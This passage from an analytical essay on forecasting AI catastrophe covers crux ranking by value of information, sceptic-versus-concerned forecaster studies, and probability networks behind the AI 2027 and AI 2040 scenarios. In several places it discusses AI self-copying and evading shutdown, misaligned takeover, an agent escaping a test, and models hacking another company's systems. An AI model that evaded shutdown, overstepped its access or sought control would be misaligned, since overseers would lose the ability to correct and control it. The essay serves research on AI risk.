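Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring rather than because of anything the sceptics said. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave 1% and the concerned group 32%, so the sceptics' low figure doesn't mainly reflect a belief that a few people would survive.

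### Measuring how much an answer would matter

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the crux event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The staff then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, since the two risks, weighted by how likely each case is, have to average out to the participant's overall estimate.

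Suppose a forecaster gives a crux a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 24% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 30% × 24% + 70% × 4%, or 10%. Learning whether the crux happens will raise this estimate by 14 points or lower it by 6, an average change of 8.4 points.

The institute uses a logarithmic version of this average, because it considers a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It calls the result the value of information. If p is the risk after the answer and q is the risk before it, the size of the change is

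D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it equals the expected improvement in a forecaster's score under a common scoring rule. With logarithms to base 10, the change is 0.0354 if the crux happens and 0.0110 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore

30% × 0.0354 + 70% × 0.0110 = 0.0183

That number is hard to interpret alone, so the institute divides it by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, a perfect question scores 0.141, so this crux has 13% of the maximum value.

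The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. Suppose a second, more sceptical forecaster considers the same crux:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 30% | 10% | |
| Risk now | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Risk if it happens | 24% | 6.4% | 17.6 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 4% | 0.4% | 3.6 points |

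To weight the last two rows, the institute needs a single probability for the crux. It takes the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which gives 17.9%. The expected gap is then 17.9% × 17.6 + 82.1% × 3.6, or 6.1 points, down from 9.

The official version again uses logarithms and measures disagreement as D(p, q) + D(q, p), where p and q are now the two people's estimates. In the example, disagreement falls from 0.094 to an expected 0.051, so the value of discrimination is 0.043, or 46% of the original disagreement. A crux is convergent if this value is positive and divergent if it is negative, which means that learning the answer is expected to increase the disagreement.

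The gap between the forecasters in this example nearly doubles if the event happens. The crux is still convergent because the event probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the more worried forecaster will worry less.

### Which questions ranked highest

Real cruxes scored much lower than the invented one. The table gives the median value of information in each group, as a percentage of the maximum, for six questions about the period to 2030.

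| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Are two major powers officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Do testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the tournament's median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
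| Do top superforecasters think a technology able to cause human extinction will very probably exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Does US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Apart from that, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technology or of an AI that had sought power.

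The question about copying and evading shutdown was the best convergent crux. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and for 49 of them some version of this question most narrowed the gap between their risk estimates. In the pair used as typical, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would move them to 0.22% and 30.5%, while a negative one would leave the sceptic at about 0.2% and move the concerned participant to 19.4%. The expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point, almost entirely because the concerned participant would lower their estimate if 2030 passed without such a finding.

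The expected change in the sceptics' risk estimates had to be small. It would be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to give more than a 10% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely. Interviewees named events that would signal growing danger at successive dates, and the team turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list.

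The team compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every popular question, none of which scored above 0.3% of the maximum. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question, at 6.3%, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively. The second, at 3.6%, was about AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from their money, the vote, free movement or the internet.

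The comparison favours the interviews, because people don't usually write popular forecasting questions as indicators of extinction. Still, it shows that a writer who picks branches from what forecasters already discuss will probably miss better ones. Popular questions were mostly about faster progress, while a larger share of the questions from the interviews were about alignment and concrete harm.

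### A panel that repeats its questions

Since 2025 the institute has also run a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. They expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040.

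Forecasts like these help a writer describe the world between branches. They are less useful for choosing the branches, unless someone also asks how each result would change the forecaster's view of what comes later.

One of the panel's results shows how a survey answer can be mistaken for a branch probability. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. Aigazine reported the experts' 23% for the rapid scenario as the odds of it happening. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid, and so could one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised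 its report after readers objected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel returned in 2026 to a question from its first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question can test whether people change their estimates in the way they said they would, which the earlier studies couldn't do. They may not, since concerned participants in the 2023 study often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates when policymakers started paying attention.

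The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that a later round covered catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The restriction is a promising place for a scenario to branch because it is usually a public decision with a known date. To use it, a writer would also need forecasters' risk estimates with and without the restriction.

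### From a crux to a branching point

A high-ranking crux makes a good branching point if it resolves early, people can observe the result, and the result changes the probabilities of later events. Few of the questions in these studies meet all three conditions.

| Candidate | Early? | Observable? | Changes later probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030 | Depends on the timeline | Mostly | Yes, for both groups |
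| World output grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | No | Yes | Yes, but people disagree about the direction |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates by 2030 | Depends on the timeline | Yes | Only for the concerned group |
| US growth averages 4% until 2030 | Depends on the timeline | Yes | No, for the median participant |

A question has to resolve early relative to the outcome. In 2023, the end of 2030 seemed early enough. But if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, many questions that resolve at the end of 2030 will be answered too late for anyone to act on them. The writer can choose an earlier deadline, such as the middle of 2027, but then needs new probabilities, because an event that had a 25% chance over seven years has a smaller chance over six months and may be more alarming if it happens that soon.

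Observability matters because people in the scenario can only react to what they can see. Answering the copying question depends on testers having access to the best models and publishing what they find. The question's wording is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "evading deactivation" could mean that a spare copy starts automatically when another stops, or whether the AI would have to break into secure computing clusters. Breaking into clusters is much harder, and a government would probably respond to it very differently.

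Another question in the 2023 study was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking counted as seeking power. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in 2026, but the answer also depends on whether OpenAI then tried to disable or destroy them, which outsiders may not be able to see. A scenario writer could instead branch on a public event, such as the company withdrawing a model.

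A risk network helps with the third condition. In the invented example, the scenario divides into one branch with a 30% chance and a 24% risk, and another with a 70% chance and a 4% risk. The first branch contains 72% of the total risk, but a writer can't tell from the crux alone why that branch is so dangerous. Alignment might turn out to be hard, rivals might start to race, or governments might fail to respond, and each leads to a different story. The writer has to decide which variables in the network the event changes, then recalculate the rest.

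For example, the concerned group would learn a lot if alignment researchers changed their minds, but mainly because something must have persuaded the researchers. It would be better to branch on that cause, perhaps a method for checking an AI's goals that works on the most capable models.

Forecasters' answers usually can't be used for decisions, because most participants treated each event as evidence about the state of the world. For example, if the US government passes strict AI rules, a forecaster may infer that something frightening has happened and raise their estimate of the risk, even if the rules themselves reduce it. A scenario that branches on a choice therefore needs a separate question about the effect of that choice, or a causal network.

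Combining several branches is harder because their effects on the risk can overlap. Suppose two events would each raise the risk from 10% to 24%. Multiplying the risk by 2.4 twice gives 58%, but if both events are signs of the same fault in the AI, the right figure may be only slightly above 24%. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Every extra question doubles the number of combinations, so a scenario built from direct estimates can branch on only a handful of questions.

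Some rare events also deserve a branch despite ranking low, which they do because the value of information gives little weight to events that forecasters consider very unlikely. For example, the median sceptic gave a 0.25% chance that, by 2030, AI would cause a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion in damage and, within three years, another that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion in damage. If that happened, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. A writer preparing a government for surprises might choose that event over a higher-ranked one.

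### Agreeing about 2030 and disagreeing about 2100

Suppose the second forecaster in the invented example also gives the crux a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 2.4% if it happens and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is still 1%. The gap between the two forecasters will be 21.6 points if the crux happens and 3.6 points if it doesn't, so the expected gap is 9 points, the same as today.

If two people agree on the chance of an event and the same person stays more worried whatever the result, learning the result can't change the expected gap between them in percentage points, because each person's possible future estimates must average out to their present one. If the result might reverse which of them is more worried, the expected gap grows. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Agreement about near-term events therefore removes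 one of the main ways forecasters could converge.

The two groups in the 2023 study agreed about some later events. Both thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields would probably exist by 2100. They also gave similar total probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about when those outcomes would happen.

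| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Very bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Very bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Very bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most mental work and AI that controls events. They thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and people might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. To capture this dispute, a scenario that branches on when powerful AI arrives also needs to branch on whether that AI then quickly gains control of physical resources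 or stays dependent on people for decades.

Forecasters can disagree even about the direction of an update. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that growth above 15% a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, others as proof that people had learned to control it. The question had the highest value of information for the concerned group, but it was also one of the most divergent. A writer could include the boom in a single storyline and branch later, on whether the AI behind it obeys its operators.

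Some of the disagreement was about more general questions than AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide the world into different categories, so asking them all about the same events can miss the source of the dispute. The same problem may have affected Carlsmith's reviewers, who all had to use his six steps.

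### How far to trust the rankings

Each group had only eleven people, so Rosenberg and colleagues checked their rankings by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random groups from the actual participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of the sceptics' questions below the first few was mostly noise.

*Conditional Trees* reports averages from seven or eight superforecasters, so one person can dominate a result. The second-best question scored about 3.6%, which eight respondents would produce if one answered 28% and the others answered zero. McCaslin and colleagues say this question did benefit from one strongly positive opinion. The study also isn't independent of the adversarial collaboration, since all eight superforecasters had taken part in that too.

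The institute also chose participants for their opinions. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, and many of the concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence of how opinion is spread among experts in general. Nearly all the superforecasters were on one side, so the effects of forecasting skill, professional training and prior opinion can't be separated. People with intermediate views might have chosen different cruxes.

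Conditional estimates are difficult even for skilled forecasters. A person who puts the overall risk at 1%, the chance of a crux at 10% and the risk if the crux happens at 50% has made a mistake, because the last two estimates imply an overall risk of at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to correct such answers, then dropped 13 of 647 sets, six because they were still incoherent and seven because they implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen.

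An answer can pass this check and still be unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from being a reason to raise their risk estimate to a reason to lower it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

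Small errors in forecasters' answers also carry over into the risk if a crux doesn't happen, because nobody asked for that risk directly. In the invented example, suppose the first forecaster puts the risk after the event at 30% instead of 24%. With the overall risk still at 10%, the risk without the event falls from 4% to 1.4%, and the crux's score more than doubles, from 13% to 27.5% of the maximum.

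It isn't safe to use group medians as inputs to a risk network either. For the copying question, the concerned group's medians were a 25% chance of a positive finding, a 25% risk if there was one and a 22.8% risk if there wasn't. Those figures imply an overall risk of 23.3%, but the group's starting median was 25%. The two can differ because each median may come from a different person. Running the network separately for each forecaster, as with MTAIR's experts, avoids this mismatch and shows whether a proposed branch matters to most forecasters or only to one.

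## Building one scenario from both kinds of model

A scenario writer who has chosen the branching points still has to decide what happens between them. That requires dates, causes, motives and some invention, each from a different source.

| Source | What it supplies | A line it could contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and growth models | Dates, speeds, quantities and feedback | AI automates research in December 2027, and progress speeds up | Whether anyone gets hurt |
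| Risk networks | Conditions, causes and branch probabilities | After an incident, the government has a 40% chance of acting | When it acts, and how capable AI is by then |
| Race models | Incentives | The leader cuts its safety budget when a rival catches up | Whether rivals trust each other enough to hold back |
| Narrative judgement | People, institutions and whatever no model covers | A cabinet member changes sides the night before the vote | How probable any of it is |

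### What went into AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

The early part of the scenario depends most on numbers. OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4 used. Until the end of 2026, the story mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team made separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff, and the forecasting company FutureSearch made independent ones. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster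 than they described.

The AI Futures Project relied more on wargames to decide how governments behave in the scenario. It drew on about 25 four-hour tabletop exercises, each with 8 to 14 players. The games start in April 2027 of the story, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, the takeoff forecast still determines the pace, but what people do with the technology comes mainly from the games and the writers' judgement.

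The games are more useful for finding branches that nobody had thought of than for estimating how likely each ending is. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the team had by then run about 100 games. Three or four had ended in the same odd position, with an international shutdown of AI, a small secret project that ignores it, and a rogue AI moving between people's laptops. That doesn't mean the position has a 4% chance of happening, because the designers picked the starting point and whoever plays the AI decides whether it is aligned. The player's decision takes the place of one of the most important probabilities in any risk network.

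### What would give its endings a probability

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, shows signs of misalignment and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. The vote is close. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to keep using Agent-4, and humanity goes extinct. In the "slowdown" ending, as TBPN Digest (2025) summarizes it, the US centralizes computing power, outside researchers join the alignment work, and OpenBrain switches to designs whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence aligned with the committee. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and the US negotiates a deal.

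Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first. They added the other because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so its presence is no evidence of how likely it is. To give each ending a probability, a risk network would have had to specify at least:

- how likely researchers are to find such signs before the vote, both when the AI is misaligned and when it isn't;
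- how likely the committee is to slow down, given those signs and the size of OpenBrain's lead over China;
- how likely a slowdown that fits within that lead is to produce an aligned AI;
- how likely China is to accept a deal;
- how likely a misaligned AI is to take over if OpenBrain races ahead.

Suppose the signs have appeared and the AI really is misaligned. With invented numbers for the remaining steps, the futures divide like this:

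| What happens after the signs appear | Probability |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain slows down, aligns its AI and gets a deal (the slowdown ending) | 30% × 40% × 50% = 6% |
| It slows down and aligns its AI, but there is no deal | 30% × 40% × 50% = 6% |
| It slows down but fails to align its AI | 30% × 60% = 18% |
| It races and the AI takes over (the race ending) | 70% × 80% = 56% |
| It races but the AI doesn't take over | 70% × 20% = 14% |

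The two published endings cover 62% of these futures. The most likely future they leave out is a slowdown that fails, so a policymaker who read only those endings could easily conclude that voting to slow down is enough.

### How AI 2040 treats policy

AI 2027 includes policy in its forecast, while the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, starts by assuming a policy. Published in July 2026, it makes a recommendation through a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. In a causal network, this would mean setting one variable by hand and predicting the rest.

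Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, but he admitted that there are many grey areas between the two. For example, Americans in the scenario get a much larger dividend from AI wealth than foreigners do, because the writers think that would happen, though they would prefer more for foreigners. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), avoids this problem by leaving out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against each story. But its five scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, so they can't have probabilities that add up to 100%.

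*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends presenting a policy as a story because many proposals run into problems as soon as somebody tries to write a plausible future in which they help. Writing the story is a good way to find a missing step, but a proposal that passes has only been shown to work in one possible future. Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objects that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. Readers can notice this more easily when the writers also give probabilities for the alternatives.

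In AI 2040, a new US president faces a choice of plans in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the writers' estimates for most of these plans. The odds are ranges across five of the writers, and the last two columns are Lifland's medians, assuming the US attempts the plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from automated coding to an AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover |
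|---|---|---|---|
| A: slowdown that the US and China can both verify | 3–15% | 6 years | 28% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 1.1 years | 60% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 1 year | 75% |

Another option, Plan S, would shut down frontier development indefinitely. The writers count it under "other" and think it might be better than Plan A if a deal could last.

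Plans C and D lead into the two endings of AI 2027, so the table provides some of the numbers that scenario lacked. Lifland estimates that a slowdown like the one in AI 2027 is still more likely than not to end in a misaligned takeover. His colleagues' estimates for Plan C range from about 20% (Ryan Greenblatt) to about 70% (Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen).

Combining the middle of each range of odds with Lifland's risks gives about a 61% chance of takeover if one of these five plans happens. This hand calculation is rough because it mixes different people's numbers. The published estimates also vary. 80,000 Hours gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening and reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%, about half of Lifland's figure for takeover alone.

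Each plan has its own capability path as well as its own risk. Under Plan D, AI research accelerates from five to 10,000 times today's speed in about a year. Under Plan A, companies stop new training for about six months in 2029, and capabilities pause again in 2035 at the level of top human experts. If the deal collapses after that, the scenario can't return to its 2029 path, because the world has kept building chips. Kokotajlo expects the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore includes ways to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

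The timing of the deal is a weakness. It comes in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so his own forecast implies about an even chance that the deal comes after full automation. He told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the scenario had started with domestic regulation, which could begin sooner.

### One trajectory from start to finish

This example has six branches, and all its probabilities are invented. It starts from one simulated future in a compute-centric model. In that future, AI automates AI research at the start of December 2027, and an AI able to take over the world arrives a year later if development continues at full speed. Futures like this make up 40% of the simulations.

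In March 2028 an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a large port. As in the earlier example about warning incidents, such an event has a 55% chance of happening and raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 73%. The government then has a 40% chance of capping companies' research computing power, starting in June.

The writer now has to go back to the compute-centric model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. If the cap cuts compute growth to a quarter of its previous rate and overall progress slows in proportion, the six months of progress that remained in June take 24 months, and the dangerous AI arrives in June 2030 instead of December 2028. This probably overstates the delay, because the paper assumes that AI's own research labour can't compensate for missing compute.

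A race model helps estimate the chance of heavy safety investment. Under a common cap, a company has less to gain by neglecting safety, so the leading company has a 70% chance of investing heavily in it, compared with 20% without a cap. Heavy investment also lowers the chance of wide deployment from 90% to 50%, because better tests give the company more reasons to hold back.

The final branch depends on everything before it. If alignment is hard and the company deploys its AI widely, the chance of catastrophe is:

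| | Low safety investment | High safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60% | 45% |
| Cap, with 18 more months to prepare | 40% | 15% |

If alignment is easy, wide deployment carries a 2% risk in all four cases. A system that the company holds back carries a 5% risk if alignment is hard and 1% if it is easy. With these numbers, the writer can follow two stories to the end:

| Step | Where the number comes from | Story with a cap | Story without a cap |
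|---|---|---|---|
| Capability path | Compute-centric model | Early automation, 40% | Early automation, 40% |
| Incident | Risk network | Yes, 55% | Yes, 55% |
| Government response | Risk network | Cap, 40% | No cap, 60% |
| Dangerous AI arrives | Compute-centric model, run again | June 2030 | December 2028 |
| Safety investment | Race model | High, 70% | Low, 80% |
| Deployment | Risk network | Wide, 50% | Wide, 90% |
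| Outcome | Risk network | No catastrophe, 89% | Catastrophe, 44% |
| **Whole story** | | **2.7%** | **4.2%** |

Across all possible continuations after the incident, including these two, the total risk of catastrophe is 13.5% with the cap and 35.8% without it. In this network, the cap causes the whole difference, because once the incident has happened, no other factor influences both the government's choice and the outcome.

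If the writer had forgotten to change the capability path, researchers would have had no extra time, and the figures in the "no cap" row would have applied under the cap too. The risk with the cap would then have been 25.1%, and about half of the cap's benefit would have disappeared. The scenario would also have been inconsistent, because AI would have advanced at full speed under a limit meant to slow it.

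A delay can also create new branches, and this one extends past the US presidential inauguration of January 2029. In roughly two of the AI Futures Project's exercises, a new administration lifted limits on computing power and a misaligned AI later took over. If a new administration lifted the cap here at the end of January, the eight months under it would have covered only two of the six months of progress. The remaining progress would take four months at full speed, so the dangerous AI would arrive around the end of May 2029, a year earlier than the cap's supporters had planned for.

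### Reporting the story and its branch

The branch with early automation, an incident and a cap has a probability of 8.8%. The story told above has a probability of only 2.7%, because it is one of several ways that branch can continue. Each further detail lowers the story's probability but leaves the branch at 8.8%. Adding five details, each with a 50% chance given the rest, would bring the story below one in a thousand.

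Adding details to a scenario can't make it more likely, but readers often feel that it does, because details make a story easier to believe. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda to students. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

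A low probability is therefore not a flaw in a detailed story, and comparing two stories by their probabilities mostly shows which one has more detail. Comparing branches defined at the same level of detail makes more sense. In the example, the writer could report an 8.8% chance of early automation followed by an incident and a cap, with a 13.5% risk of catastrophe within that branch. The story would then be presented as one illustration of that branch. The writer should also say that 60% of the simulated futures follow other capability paths, which the story doesn't cover.

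A scenario set in a forecast's most likely year should give the median next to it, because the median can be well after that year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. The year in AI 2027's title was its writers' most likely single year, but their medians were later. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they finished the scenario was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Many people read the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027, and in November 2025 its writers added a note to correct this.

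## How the two kinds of model have failed

AI 2027 and several compute-centric models are now old enough to compare with events. The models have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and their developers have often discovered this within months. Risk networks have been tested much less, because the main outcome they model is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### From 2050 to 2027

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Much of the error came from underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Her three trends together would have multiplied effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025. In METR's eight-parameter model, Kwa used the rates of January 2026, which multiply it by 13 a year. The 100,000-fold gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors takes about 13 years to close at her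 rate and 4.5 years at Kwa's. The comparison is rough because the two measure software efficiency slightly differently.

Forecasts for a single year have had the same problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best result then was about five hours. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The new score was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks left that were hard enough.

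AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress in most of its numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Its writers had expected slower progress than the scenario described, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

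In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal also criticized the scenario's timeline models at length. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. One disputed feature was a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon after ten times the first doubling time, whether the AI starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks.

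The AI Futures Project's replacement model of December 2025 put automated coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because it assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less. Kokotajlo's median dates then moved back again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
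| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so the shift since December 2025 is larger than the dates suggest.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

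The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

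Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues also inferred. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. A speed-up of 1.7 put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, even though most of that scenario's other numbers were behind schedule.

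Other readings of METR's data make the model look less wrong. The last column applies the same 80% to each figure:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement (95% interval) | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 1.7 (1.4–2.4) |
| Across different analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Overall range that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 | 1.2–2.6 |

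The low end is unsurprising because the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. Benchmark scores are also close to the maximum. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and it thought much of the redacted evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

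One rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out, in response to the findings, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up similarly until late 2025. If the same training method caused both speedups, AI assistance may explain much less of Anthropic's. This explanation fits the public scores but doesn't address the evidence that METR saw and couldn't publish.

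Another possibility is a one-time jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models. METR argues against a jump as the only explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. A forecaster who extends that line will expect less progress in 2027 than one who treats the whole rise as acceleration.

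### Why filtering can fail

In November Lifland and colleagues kept only those simulations from their existing model that showed a speed-up of about 1.7. If such a speed-up usually accompanies high research taste in the simulations, this filter also raises the estimate of AI's research taste today. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. The simulation result and METR's finding may be compatible, since a median researcher might not make such contributions alone either.

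Filtering can only select from futures the model can produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeller is 90% sure of the model's structure, under which the observed speed-up had a 4% chance. The modeller assigns the other 10% to an explanation outside the model, such as a late gain from reasoning training, under which the speed-up had a 40% chance. Observing the speed-up should then lower the modeller's confidence in the structure from 90% to 47%. Filtering can't reveal that drop, because it compares simulated futures only with one another. If the surviving futures give a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the outside explanation gives 30%, the combined chance is 58%.

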